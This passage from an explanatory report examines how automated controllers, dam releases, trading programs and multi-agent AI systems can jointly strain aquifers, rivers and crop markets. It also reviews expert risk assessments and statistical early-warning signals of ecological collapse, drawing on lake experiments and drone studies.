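Lambert and colleagues attribute the smaller difference after 2018 partly to the neighbours, who then adopted a looser limit of 76 inches over five years. But the neighbours had used an average of only 55 inches in the previous five years, so the new limit required no reduction from the typical farm. It may have restrained a few heavy users, or the neighbours may have changed their habits for other reasons.

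The Sheridan-6 farmers didn't use up their allowance either, pumping about three-quarters of the 114,000 acre-feet available in the first five years. A farmer who doesn't know how dry the fourth and fifth summers will be has a good reason to save some water. The group had chosen its own limit and then voted to keep it when it could have had a looser one, so a cap imposed on unwilling farmers might work less well.

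Circle of Blue's *Kansas Farmers Cut Ogallala Water Use* reports a Kansas Geological Survey finding that five years of conservation in Sheridan County slowed the decline in groundwater levels by two-thirds. Unlike savings measured only at the farm, this result shows a change in the aquifer itself.

People also managed this allowance. A controller with a short planning horizon could use most of it in two dry summers unless its designer divided the total into yearly limits. Staggering sprinkler days, as in Lunstad and Sowby's simulation, would reduce peak demand on the pipes but wouldn't change total water use.

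### Dam releases and river insects

Irrigation reduces the amount of water in a river, but hydropower can do damage merely by changing the time of day at which the water arrives. Many dams release more water when electricity demand is high and less at night, a practice called *hydropeaking*. Below Glen Canyon Dam, hydropeaking makes the Colorado River rise and fall every day through the Grand Canyon.

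Kennedy, Muehlbauer and colleagues (2016), in *Flow Management for Hydropower Extirpates Aquatic Insects, Undermining River Food Webs*, studied how hydropeaking, the practice of varying dam releases to follow electricity demand, affects insects that fish, birds and bats eat. Many species, including most mayflies, lay their eggs at the river's edge, just below the waterline. If the water drops a few hours later, the eggs dry out and die. The researchers' model of the insects' life cycle predicted that hydropeaking would eliminate these species but spare those that lay in open water, where the eggs stay wet.

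The daily wave takes many hours to travel down the canyon, so low water arrives at dusk in some places and in the middle of the day in others. Midges lay their eggs mostly around dusk. Eggs laid when the river is low stay wet as it rises, while those laid when it is high end up on dry rock as it falls. River guides and other volunteers collected more than 2,500 light-trap samples along the canyon, and midges were more abundant where low water coincided with dusk.

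This pattern is stronger evidence than a comparison of dammed and undammed rivers would be. Glen Canyon Dam also releases cold, clear water, which affects insects, but temperature changes gradually along the canyon and wouldn't make midge numbers rise and fall with the timing of the tide. A survey of other dammed rivers in the western United States was also consistent with the model, with fewer mayflies and related insects where flows fluctuated more. The survey is weaker evidence because the dams differ in many other ways.

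In 2018, dam managers began testing a remedy called "bug flows". From May to August, they kept the release low and steady at weekends and let it follow electricity demand on weekdays. Eggs laid on a Saturday would then stay under water through the following week, because the weekday flow would seldom drop much below the weekend level. The managers repeated the bug flows in several later summers. The river carried the same amount of water each month, so the cost came from generating less power at the most valuable hours.

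The title of a 2022 paper by Deemer, Yackulic and colleagues states one of its results: *Experimental reductions in subdaily flow fluctuations increased gross primary productivity for 425 river kilometers downstream*. Gross primary productivity is the amount of organic matter that algae and plants make by photosynthesis, and much of the river's food web depends on it. Productivity responds within days, so alternating steady weekend flows with fluctuating weekday flows allows repeated comparisons on the same river.

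Scientists also reported more caddisflies in the first summer of the trial. This is weaker evidence that the steady weekend flows caused the change, because insects take weeks or months to mature, their numbers vary between years, and the Grand Canyon has no comparable river to serve as a control. Two days of steady flow a week may also be too little to bring back species that have already disappeared, which would have to recolonise from tributaries.

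Dispatchers and control software follow demand together at such dams, and none of these studies separates their contributions. The insect eggs dry out whether a person or a program sets the releases, so the studies show how a river responds when releases follow a power target. A learning controller with the same target would have the same effect. Each study covers a single dam, so they do not show how several controllers would respond to each other. Designers could still use the trial's rule about the timing of releases on two days of the week, because it is easy to write into scheduling software, unlike a general goal such as "protect the insects."

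### Trading programs and crop prices

Crop markets are a closer example of automated systems acting on one another, because trading programs respond to prices and volumes that other programs have just created. A *futures contract* fixes a price now for delivery later. Farmers use these contracts to protect against falling prices, and grain buyers often base their cash offers on futures prices.

Orders on the main US exchanges carry a tag that identifies them as manual or automated. Using these records in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (2015), Haynes and Roberts, economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, found that automated trading made up about two-fifths of volume in grain and oilseed futures between 2012 and 2014. The share was nearer half in their later update, and it was much higher in currency futures. The automated tag covers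 everything from programs that split large orders into small pieces to high-frequency traders, so it can't show how many programs learned from data.

A 2019 CFTC staff report, *Impact of Automated Orders in Futures Markets*, found that automated orders had increased in most commodity markets without a matching rise in volatility. This is some evidence that automation doesn't make ordinary trading days more volatile, but weather, harvests and government crop reports also move prices, and comparing trends can't separate their effects from those of automation. Volatility measures averaged over a day or longer can also miss a crash that reverses within minutes.

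The best-studied crash of that kind took place in a stock-index market on 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company's program began to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon began to sell them, largely to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

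Such a rule can make the program's sales accelerate. In a simplified calculation, if each contract the program sells changes hands $m$ times in the next minute, it adds $m$ to the volume and causes the program to sell $0.09m$ more contracts. Once $m$ exceeds about 11, each contract sold leads to the sale of more than one further contract. At the worst point, high-frequency traders exchanged about 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell by 5% in under five minutes and began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

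*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) compared high-frequency traders' behaviour on the day of the crash with their behaviour on the three days before. Their trading pattern didn't change as prices fell, so their programs were doing what they normally did in conditions where it no longer worked. Misuse may also have contributed. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing orders he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016.

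Investigators knew the time and account behind every trade, but they couldn't rerun the afternoon without the selling program, and the exchange disputed how much the program was to blame. The event shows that simple rules can amplify one another when each uses the others' activity as its signal. Learning programs could do the same if they treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, though the crash isn't evidence of how likely they are to learn this.

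Such moves are only weakly linked to food prices. A price that falls and recovers within minutes can hurt a farmer whose automatic sell order goes through at the bottom, but it gives a miller or supermarket little reason to change its prices. Even lasting changes in crop prices have a smaller effect on shop prices. If wheat makes up 5% of the price of a loaf, a 10% rise in wheat adds 0.5% to the price of bread. The effect would be larger where people buy grain with little processing. The longer debate over whether speculation raised food prices in 2007 and 2008 mainly concerned investment funds that held crop futures for months, rather than programs reacting to one another within seconds.

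## What expert assessments claim

Very little evidence on interaction effects comes from AI systems that manage real water or crops, so several groups have tried to judge the risks in advance, using workshops, literature reviews, invented scenarios and a large survey. Their reports contain useful distinctions and a few testable claims, but they record what informed people think might happen.

### Where the judgements come from

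Galaz and colleagues developed their account around two workshops in Princeton and New York in 2019, and did not attempt a systematic review. Hammond and colleagues drew on published research, real events and some new experiments. Their report has 44 contributors from AI companies, universities and research institutes, but according to a note, they do not necessarily endorse every claim. Darius and colleagues, at the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS in Berlin, surveyed earlier work and built two scenarios, one about a smart electricity grid and one about social welfare.

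*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), written for the German Informatics Society, combines a literature review with six interviews. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk.

These five assessments are not independent. Darius and colleagues describe the work of Hammond and colleagues as the closest to their own and generalise many of its risks. Schön and colleagues cite Galaz and colleagues repeatedly, and at least four contributors to the Hammond report also took part in the 2026 survey. The reports also share evidence. Hammond and colleagues support the claim that small errors can compound in networks by citing the network model by Buldyrev and colleagues and the flash-crash study by Kirilenko and colleagues. Treating their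 report as further evidence would therefore count those two studies twice.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents by what the agents are trying to achieve. The examples in the last column apply these categories to water.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Seven gates all try to hold a canal at its target level and overshoot |
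| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | A turbine scheduler and irrigation controllers leave a riverbed dry |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where they ought to compete | Sellers' programs in a water market all learn to hold out for high prices |

The distinction matters because the same remedy can help with one problem and worsen another. If the canal gates could exchange messages, they could take turns and stop overshooting. Messages would help less between the turbine scheduler and the farms, because their owners want different things. In the simulated treatment plant, messages were not enough when each valve controller was rewarded only for its own results. Among the sellers, messages could make collusion easier.

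The categories fit simple equipment less well. The data centres in Virginia disconnected because a counter reached three, which is hard to describe as a failure to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that agents' incompetence or vulnerability sometimes matters more than their objectives. That would often be true of today's irrigation timers and pump controls.

The report also lists seven risk factors for these failures, two of which are especially relevant to shared resources. *Network effects* occur when a small change in the agents or their connections greatly changes the behaviour of the whole group. Examples include errors that spread, connections that change, and identical agents that fail together. *Destabilising dynamics* arise when systems adapt to one another, which can produce feedback loops, endless cycles or sudden jumps in behaviour.

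*Distributional shift*, another instance of destabilising dynamics, has received little attention in water management. It happens when conditions move away from those a system learned from. Suppose a reservoir controller learned its releases while the farms downstream ran on timers and took 4 units of water every day. The farms then install controllers that follow the weather and take 2 units on cool days and 6 on hot ones, while the climate and the reservoir's software stay the same. If half the days are hot, average demand is still 4, so annual totals look normal, but the reservoir now releases too little on every hot day.

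The remaining five factors are information asymmetries, selection pressures, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (groups acquiring goals or abilities that no member has), and security weaknesses. The beer game is an example of information asymmetry. Hammond and colleagues do not claim to know how common these problems will be, and they call for new methods to find out how likely and severe they are.

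### Efficient farms and fragile landscapes

Galaz and colleagues focus more directly on farming, forestry and fishing. They count companies and cite a record $1.5 billion invested in agricultural technology in 2017 and venture capital growth of 80% a year since 2012. They also cite forecasts of nearly 12 million connected sensors on farms by 2023 and a $6.1 billion market for precision forestry by 2024. China stands out in their own investment data. These figures measure money and equipment, so they show that companies expected automation to spread, but not how much farmers rely on it or how it affects the land.

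They name four systemic risks: biased algorithms; unequal access to the technology; cascading failures and outside disruptions; and a trade-off between efficiency and resilience. Bias includes using a model in a setting it doesn't fit, for example when a small farm follows advice from software trained on data from large farms. It can also develop over time, because an ecosystem may change until a model's historical data no longer describe it.

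They argue that cascading failure is a risk because each new sensor, model or machine adds connections to food systems that are already complicated. They borrow the idea of "normal accidents", in which complex systems produce unexpected failures without any outside cause. A failure on a network of connected farms might then spread along a regional supply chain. The clearest food-industry case in their article is the ransomware attack that shut meat plants in the United States in June 2021. It shows how dependent food production is on software, but because the attack was deliberate, it provides little evidence about interactions among systems that are working properly.

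The efficiency argument starts from a well-known pattern in industrial agriculture, where landscapes that produce high yields of a few crops have lost biodiversity and other benefits, such as flood regulation, and have become more vulnerable to drought and pests. Galaz and colleagues suggest that AI could speed this up by encouraging bigger and more uniform fields, because automation pays best on large farms that can spread its cost over many acres.

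In a hypothetical region, ten farms choose between two crops. Crop A yields 10 units in a normal year and 2 in a pest year, while crop B always yields 8. One year in ten is a pest year.

| Planting | Total in a normal year | Total in a pest year | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten farms plant A | 100 | 20 | 92 |
| Five plant A and five plant B | 90 | 50 | 86 |

Software that maximised each farm's average yield would recommend A to everyone. The region would gain 10 units in a normal year and lose 30 in a pest year, when no neighbours would have a good harvest to sell. If uniform planting also helped the pest to spread and made pest years three times as common, the average would drop to 76, well below the mixed region's. Even if each farm's software had estimated the old risk correctly, that estimate could be wrong once all the farms followed the same advice.

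Even without AI, a human adviser or a high market price could push farms towards the same crop. Galaz and colleagues concede that it will be hard to measure whether AI makes landscapes simpler, because many other forces change how people use land.

Schön and colleagues place similar concerns in a framework with three levels. *Structural conditions*, such as concentrated power, weak regulation, market pressure and opaque technology, shape how companies develop AI. *Amplification mechanisms* then spread the environmental damage. They include rebound effects and path dependence, where early choices make later changes difficult. The *impacts* range from depleted resources to the loss of local and Indigenous knowledge.

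The framework is useful for tracing possible chains of causes, such as the one from subsidised nozzles to heavier pumping in Kansas. That case involved no AI, and the framework's fit with it does not show that the framework can predict new cases.

One of the three case studies in the German report concerns agriculture and biodiversity. The others cover waste management and oil and gas, and each draws on two interviews. Schön and colleagues say they use the interviews as illustrations, not as empirical evidence. They designed the questions around their framework and sorted the answers into its categories, so the interviews were unlikely to contradict the framework.

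### A smart grid full of trading agents

Darius and colleagues present a scenario in which AI agents trade energy in a hierarchical smart grid, and they describe four patterns. The first is herding, in which trading agents behave alike and make the market volatile. The second is tacit collusion, in which agents keep prices high without any explicit agreement. The third is chaotic market behaviour among agents of different kinds, so variety alone is no protection. In the fourth, agents develop a form of communication that nobody designed.

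A market in water rights could in principle behave the same way. After a dry forecast, farms' programs might all try to buy on the same morning. Sellers' programs might learn that withholding water rights is profitable, and prices might then swing without settling as different programs react to one another. Eventually the programs might use small offers at odd prices as signals to one another.

How much this would harm the river depends on the rules of the market. If the rights add up to a safe total and the authorities enforce them, even erratic trading can't increase the season's withdrawals. It can still determine which farms go without water, and it can concentrate withdrawals in one week or one stretch of river. Where the rights already exceed what the river can supply, a fall in price could bring unused rights into use and make the shortage worse.

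Darius and colleagues also give a reason for caution about such translations. They stress that risks depend on their setting, and that the pattern of interactions behind a financial collapse probably won't occur in any other field. A scenario about electricity trading can therefore raise questions about water markets, but answering them requires studying the market concerned.

### How 272 experts ranked the risks

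Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion or environmental devastation across a continent.

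One of the 24 categories was multi-agent risks, including conflict, collusion and cascading failures, and 109 of the experts claimed expertise in it. The category was not among the top five on any of the three main measures. The last column of the table gives the resulting bounds on its score.

| Measure | Score of the fifth-ranked risk | Multi-agent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5, without new mitigations | 3.44 | 3.44 or less |
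| Chance of catastrophe with practical mitigations | 11% | 5–10% |
| Share of experts who put it among their three main concerns | 21.6% | 21.6% or less |

Every risk in the survey, even exposure to toxic content, was given at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years, so an estimate of 5–10% is less alarming than it sounds. People who have 100 points to divide among five outcomes may put a few on catastrophe even if they think it very unlikely. The lower part of the range may therefore reflect the format of the question as much as any belief about AI agents. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues.

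The experts also disagreed a good deal. Only 26.8% of them put the most common concern, weapons and cyberattacks, in their top three, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if they had chosen at random. Their estimates of typical harm were fairly close, around the middle of the scale, but their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed sharply.

Written comments on multi-agent risks are similarly split. One expert feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents that nobody could switch off to find a fault, and compared deploying them to releasing an invasive species. Another called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own" and expected controls on individual systems to limit the damage. If the second expert is right, the ranking understates how much interactions matter, because some of the harm they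 cause would count under cyberattacks or another category.

The survey's groupings are too broad to be much help on water and food. Agriculture is in the same category as mining, construction and manufacturing, and the typical vulnerability rating for that category was 2 to 3 out of 5. Utilities are grouped with shops and transport companies. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary page, sectors with lower ratings use less AI, so agriculture's rating could rise as farms automate.

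Experts gave the "environmental harm" category a 12% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. The examples in the category's definition are the energy that data centres use and the materials and emissions behind AI hardware, so the experts were probably not thinking of software that overdraws an aquifer. Only 34 of them claimed expertise in this category, the fewest for any risk.

### Objections and replies

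These assessments claim more than the evidence supports. Hammond and colleagues reply that groups of advanced AI agents are still rare and mostly operate in controlled places such as automated warehouses, so their clean record so far is weak evidence that wider use would be safe. Schön and colleagues favour precaution because some environmental damage may be irreversible. Both replies are good reasons to take cheap measures that are useful anyway, such as better monitoring, but weaker reasons to delay a controller that would save water this summer. Researchers could also test some of the claims now, for example by comparing how crop diversity changed in districts that adopted precision farming early and in similar districts that adopted it late.

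Many of the problems also long predate AI. Farmers overpumped aquifers and planted uniform crops before they had learning software. Hammond and colleagues accept that their risk factors are not specific to AI, but argue that AI systems differ enough from people and companies to create new versions of these problems and make new solutions possible. One difference is that software is easy to copy, so a single model can run as millions of agents. Schön and colleagues similarly point out that a few models and datasets dominate AI while its uses spread across many sectors.

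This reply works well for correlated action, since identical software can make thousands of farms act alike. It works less well for joint depletion, because pumps that take too much in total exhaust a water supply whether farmers, timers or AI agents control them. Calling that an AI problem could lead a regulator to inspect software when a limit on total pumping would be more effective. Researchers would have to compare similar resources under human and automated control to show that AI had made the problem worse. None of the five reports makes this comparison.

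The reports focus less on the benefits of better control. Galaz and colleagues deliberately leave aside AI's uses against climate change, though they mention better monitoring and suggest that AI could support decentralised farming systems like the traditional ones in Bali, which adapt well to change. Schön and colleagues admit that their report may seem "techno-pessimistic" and say they focus on risks to help people manage them early. They also propose weighing social benefits against environmental harms before any large-scale deployment. Saeri and colleagues asked only about harm, not about the costs or side effects of preventing it.

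A water utility deciding whether to automate needs to know the benefits as well as the risks. In Lunstad and Sowby's simulation, the same sprinkler controllers could create a peak in demand or roughly halve it, depending on their schedules. A list of risks would leave out the reduction.

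## Statistical warnings of ecological collapse

Much ecological research on better monitoring concerns *early-warning signals*, statistical changes in data that can precede a regime shift. Researchers can calculate them without a model of the ecosystem or a list of who is using it, so in principle one sensor in a lake could detect the combined effect of many automated systems.

### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

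*Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019) models a lake that receives phosphorus from the surrounding land. The water stays clear until the inflow reaches about 1.00 gram per square metre a year. Above that level, the sediment releases much of its stored phosphorus, and algae turn the lake murky. The water clears again only if the inflow falls below about 0.52 grams. The higher limit is a *tipping point*, a level of pressure at which a slight increase causes a large change.

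A system close to a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances, which is called *critical slowing down*. The logistic fish stock from the theory section recovers from losing a few fish because a smaller stock regrows faster. Near half capacity, though, regrowth hardly changes with stock size, so there is almost no extra growth to replace the lost fish.

A simple model shows what this does to the data. Let $x_t$ be the gap between the stock and its resting level in round $t$:

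$$x_{t+1} = f x_t + \text{noise}$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of a disturbance that remains one round later, and the noise is a new random shock each round with variance $s^2$. If $f$ is 0.5, a loss of 10 shrinks to 0.3 after five rounds. If $f$ is 0.9, the same loss shrinks only to 5.9 after five rounds, and new shocks add to it.

Once the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, their variance $V$ is the same from one round to the next. Each round keeps $f^2$ of the old variance and adds $s^2$, so $V = f^2V + s^2$, which gives

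$$V = \frac{s^2}{1-f^2}$$

As $f$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from $1.33s^2$ to $5.26s^2$. Successive readings also become more alike. The correlation between each reading and the next, called the *lag-1 autocorrelation*, equals $f$ in this model.

For the logistic stock, $f$ is the slope $1 + r(1-2S/K)$ at the level where the stock settles. The next table applies this to the identical systems that each withdrew 22 units a round.

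| Systems | Stock | $f$ | Rounds for a small loss to halve | Variance, in multiples of $s^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 942 | 0.65 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 874 | 0.70 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 792 | 0.77 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 673 | 0.86 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Tipping point (100 units withdrawn) | 500 | 1 | never | no limit |

In each of the first four rows, the average level stays flat, but the fluctuations around it show that the stock is losing its ability to recover. An engineer who checked only the average would miss this.

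### From a sensor record to a warning

Before looking for warning signs in real data, analysts remove trends and regular cycles, because a steady rise makes neighbouring readings alike even if the ecosystem is healthy. Batt and colleagues fitted a straight line and a daily cycle to sensor readings from a lake, then analysed what was left over.

The next step is to choose a window, such as the latest 28 days, and calculate the variance and autocorrelation within it. The window then moves forward by one reading and the calculation starts again. With readings $x_1$ to $x_N$, measured from their average, the autocorrelation is approximately

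$$\frac{x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + \dots + x_{N-1}x_N}{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_N^2}$$

A short window responds quickly but gives a rough estimate of autocorrelation. With 28 readings and a true autocorrelation of 0.65, the typical error is about 0.14. If two separate windows were compared, the rise from 0.65 to 0.86 in the table would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance. For a fish stock that scientists survey once a year, each window would take 28 years to fill.

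The final step is to test whether a rise could be due to chance. Neighbouring 28-day windows share 27 of their readings, so the indicators drift smoothly up or down even when nothing has changed. One test is to simulate many records with a constant $f$ and count how often they produce an equally large rise. Another is to monitor a similar ecosystem nearby with the same weather but not the same pressure.

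### Two experiments in Peter Lake

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the theory by changing the food web of Peter Lake, a small lake in Michigan. Small fish dominated the lake at first, and it held only 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish. The researchers added 42 more bass in 2008 and 2009, and by late August 2009 the lake also held almost 1,300 young bass. They left a neighbouring lake, where bass already dominated, unchanged for comparison.

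The researchers tracked chlorophyll, the pigment in algae, because a change in the fish affects the tiny animals that graze on algae. They calculated the warning indicators over 28-day windows. In July 2009, chlorophyll in Peter Lake was recovering from disturbances at a rate close to zero, and its autocorrelation was close to 1. Its variance was high for most of that summer. The number of small fish did not fall to the reference lake's level until about August 2010, so the signals came more than a year before the transition finished.

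However, the food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared, so a manager would have had less than that year to prevent the change. Carpenter and colleagues also say they designed the experiment to maximise the chance of detection by changing the lake slowly, sampling it daily and using a reference lake. *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison account of the work, adds that such intense monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

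Michael Pace of the University of Virginia led a second experiment in 2015, published in 2017, to test whether a warning could come early enough to act on. From 1 June, the team fertilised Peter Lake every day with nitrogen and about 80 grams of phosphorus to cause a bloom of cyanobacteria (blue-green algae). One comparison lake received no fertiliser and another received it throughout. The team had decided beforehand to stop fertilising Peter Lake once its indicators differed from those of the unfertilised lake by a set amount.

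The indicators crossed that threshold after four weeks, and fertilisation ended on 29 June. According to the University of Virginia, algae in Peter Lake then declined quickly to about the level in the unfertilised lake, while a large bloom formed in the lake still receiving nutrients. Pace says the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom. Carpenter, a co-author, gave a range of two to about six weeks in PBS Wisconsin's *Study shows possible way to head off algal blooms*.

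This is stronger evidence than a search through old data because the preset rule kept the researchers from adjusting the method once they knew the outcome. But with only one lake per treatment, some other difference between the lakes may have contributed to the result. The team could stop adding nutrients in a day, but in a farming catchment, phosphorus already in the soil would keep washing into the lake after every farm's fertiliser software had stopped recommending more. Pace says in *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016) that "it would be better to reduce nutrient inputs from the start".

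The lead time also varies widely. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) examined six lake-years of data that included five blooms. Warnings came between 1 and 61 days ahead, and one peak had no warning. A reservoir operator would have many more options with 61 days' notice than with one.

### Satellites and machine-learning detectors

Recent work has moved from experimental lakes to routine monitoring. The preprint *Ecosystem metabolism as an early warning indicator of lake algal blooms* (Tassone, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses water-quality records from eight American lakes to estimate each lake's metabolism, meaning how much organic matter its plants and algae produce and how much its organisms consume. Warning statistics based on metabolism detected 86% of blooms. But the primary warning indicators were water temperature and chlorophyll,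 which sensors measure directly, so the extra modelling needed to estimate metabolism can at most supplement them.

The comparison of alarm rules may be more useful to a water manager. The usual test, Kendall's tau, measures how consistently an indicator has been rising. An alarm that goes off when the indicator crosses a set threshold detected more blooms, gave earlier warnings and produced fewer false alarms than Kendall's tau.

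Satellites can monitor forests and rangelands without ground sensors, but clouds leave gaps in the records. Liu, Morr and colleagues (2026) show in *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators* that each missing reading removes one value from the variance calculation but two pairs of values from the autocorrelation calculation. Outliers bias the autocorrelation downwards, which makes vegetation look more resilient than it is.

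Liu, Morr and colleagues prove that estimates of variance and autocorrelation are mathematically linked and agree even in series of random numbers. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that an ecosystem is slowing down, although analysts often become more confident when both indicate the same change in resilience.

A typical machine-learning detector is a neural network trained on many simulated records, some of which lead to a tipping point. It then estimates whether a new record resembles those that do. According to the review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), such networks can handle systems that change on several time scales at once, without needing the systems' equations. They also show promise for collapses caused by pressure changing too fast, which matters if automated systems spread quickly through a basin. *Echoes Before Collapse* (2025) applies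 deep learning to *flickering*, where a system jumps between two states before settling into one. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) instead relies on a single traditional indicator, variance.

A network trained on simulations learns the patterns in them. If half of its training records end in collapse but only one real lake in a hundred collapses, the network may give far too many false alarms unless its users adjust for the difference.

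### False alarms and missed collapses

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when collapse is rare. Suppose an agency monitors 1,000 lakes, of which 10 will shift this year. Its detector catches 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 990, or 99 lakes. Only one alarm in 12 is correct. That many false alarms would be tolerable if the response were an extra water sample, but not if it were a ban on irrigation.

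Boettiger and Hastings (2012) argue in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* that studies of past collapses overstate how well the signals work. A stable population can collapse by chance alone when several harmful shocks follow one another. The readings before such a collapse drift in one direction, so their variance and autocorrelation tend to rise even though $f$ has not changed. A researcher who collects only records that ended in collapse will find many such rises and may mistake them for critical slowing down. The remedy is to include records of ecosystems that did not collapse, as the Peter Lake experiments did with their comparison lakes.

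Managers also have to act before they know the outcome. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* found no warning signals in either species. According to the paper, simulations and laboratory studies judge the signals after the fact, and criteria are needed for how large a change indicates imminent collapse. Without such criteria, the absence of a signal could mean that the birds are safe or that the method doesn't work for them.

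Some collapses give no warning. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* presents examples from ecological models. Carpenter and colleagues' 2011 paper lists several reasons why warnings may fail, including large measurement errors and pressure that rises too fast. The stock in the table above illustrates the problem of fast-rising pressure. With four systems, $f$ is 0.86. A fifth raises withdrawals from 88 to 110 in a single step, so the stock passes its tipping point without going through values of $f$ between 0.86 and 1. Software that a supplier installs on hundreds of farms in one season could have the same effect.

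Other declines involve no tipping point. In the simplified aquifer with a recharge of 100 and withdrawals of 110, neither amount depends on the water level, so a shock never fades and $f$ is 1 whether the aquifer is full or nearly empty. Autocorrelation gives no warning of this decline, although a graph of the water level shows it. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* similarly divides ecological changes into types and predicts critical slowing down in only some of them.

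Direct tests of recovery avoid some of these problems. *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation* found slower regrowth where flooding was heavier. The study also looked for this loss of resilience in spatial patterns, but the trends were statistically significant at only one of two Dutch sites. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* explains the reasoning behind measuring how long a system takes to return after a small disturbance. Clearing a small patch of marsh and timing its regrowth takes longer than analysing an existing record, but it measures recovery directly.

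### How control hides slow recovery

All of these methods assume that the readings show how the ecosystem recovers by itself. If a controller pushes the level back towards its target, the readings show the ecosystem and the controller together. Suppose the controller removes a fraction $k$ of the gap each round. The model becomes

$$x_{t+1} = (f-k)\,x_t + \text{noise}$$

The next table uses $k = 0.4$, with variances in multiples of $s^2$.

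| $f$ without control | Variance without control | Autocorrelation with control | Variance with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.1 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 1.1 | unstable | 0.7 | 1.96 |

In the second row, a fragile resource with a controller produces the same readings as a healthy resource without one. In the third, the resource would collapse without the controller, yet its readings look normal. If a pump reaches full power or a reservoir runs out of water to release, the controller can no longer compensate and the resource starts to collapse.

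The autocorrelation still rises from row to row, so an analyst with a long record could notice the change if $k$ stayed fixed. But if an adaptive controller raised $k$ by exactly as much as $f$ increased, the readings would not change at all, and only the record of the controller's actions would show that it was working harder.

Experiments with drones support monitoring the corrections that an automated controller makes. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) flew a four-rotor drone with increasingly damaged propellers. It lost control consistently at around 30% damage and occasionally at 15%, but at 10% it still followed its course closely. Over 247 flights, the researchers calculated the autocorrelation of the rotor speeds, which reflect the controller's corrections. Autocorrelation tended to be higher with damage. A reading at 10% damage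 was higher than an undamaged one about 59% of the time, and a reading at 15% damage was higher 76% of the time. If damage made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

A 59% chance is too weak to justify an alarm from one reading, but evidence from many flights could add up. The method also needs a baseline from a healthy drone, and it does not indicate how close the drone is to losing control or why.

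In a follow-up, *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (2026), van Beers, Kim and colleagues simulated a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. When they doubled the force tipping the pole over, the controller's average error stayed tiny, but the median autocorrelation of the force it applied to the cart rose from 0.74 to 0.79. At three times the original tipping force, the pole fell in 98% of runs.

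These machines take many readings a second and have one controller each. A reservoir with one release decision a day would take months to produce a comparable record, and the seasons would change in the meantime.

### When steadiness makes collapse more likely

Controlling fluctuations can also bring an ecosystem closer to collapse. In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) simulated a fished population, a rangeland grazed by cattle and a lake that receives phosphorus. In each model, a manager reduced fluctuations over periods of a few years, for example by adjusting sewage plant discharge or the total fish catch.

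In all three models, reducing short-term variation made the ecosystem leave its desirable state at a lower level of pollution, fishing or grazing. It also increased variation over longer periods. A lake may survive one bad year but not the long run of bad years that these slower swings bring. When the manager smoothed the fish catch, the average catch also rose slightly, which added to the pressure. Allowing more short-term variation on the rangeland kept the grass abundant at every cattle density tested.

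This seems to conflict with the previous table, where control kept a failing resource going. The controller there corrected the level of the stock itself, without limits or delays. Carpenter, Brock and colleagues instead simulated managers who smoothed the shocks or the yield, which leaves slow swings in place. Many automated systems are closer to this second case, since city utilities want a steady supply and food companies want steady deliveries. The results come from models, though, and people have good reasons to want a predictable supply of food and water.

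The 2015 paper adds that managing variance spoils it as a warning signal. *Variance-based control of regime shifts* (2014) models a controller that uses rising variance as its cue to restore stability. If several owners' controllers used the same cue, they might all respond at once.

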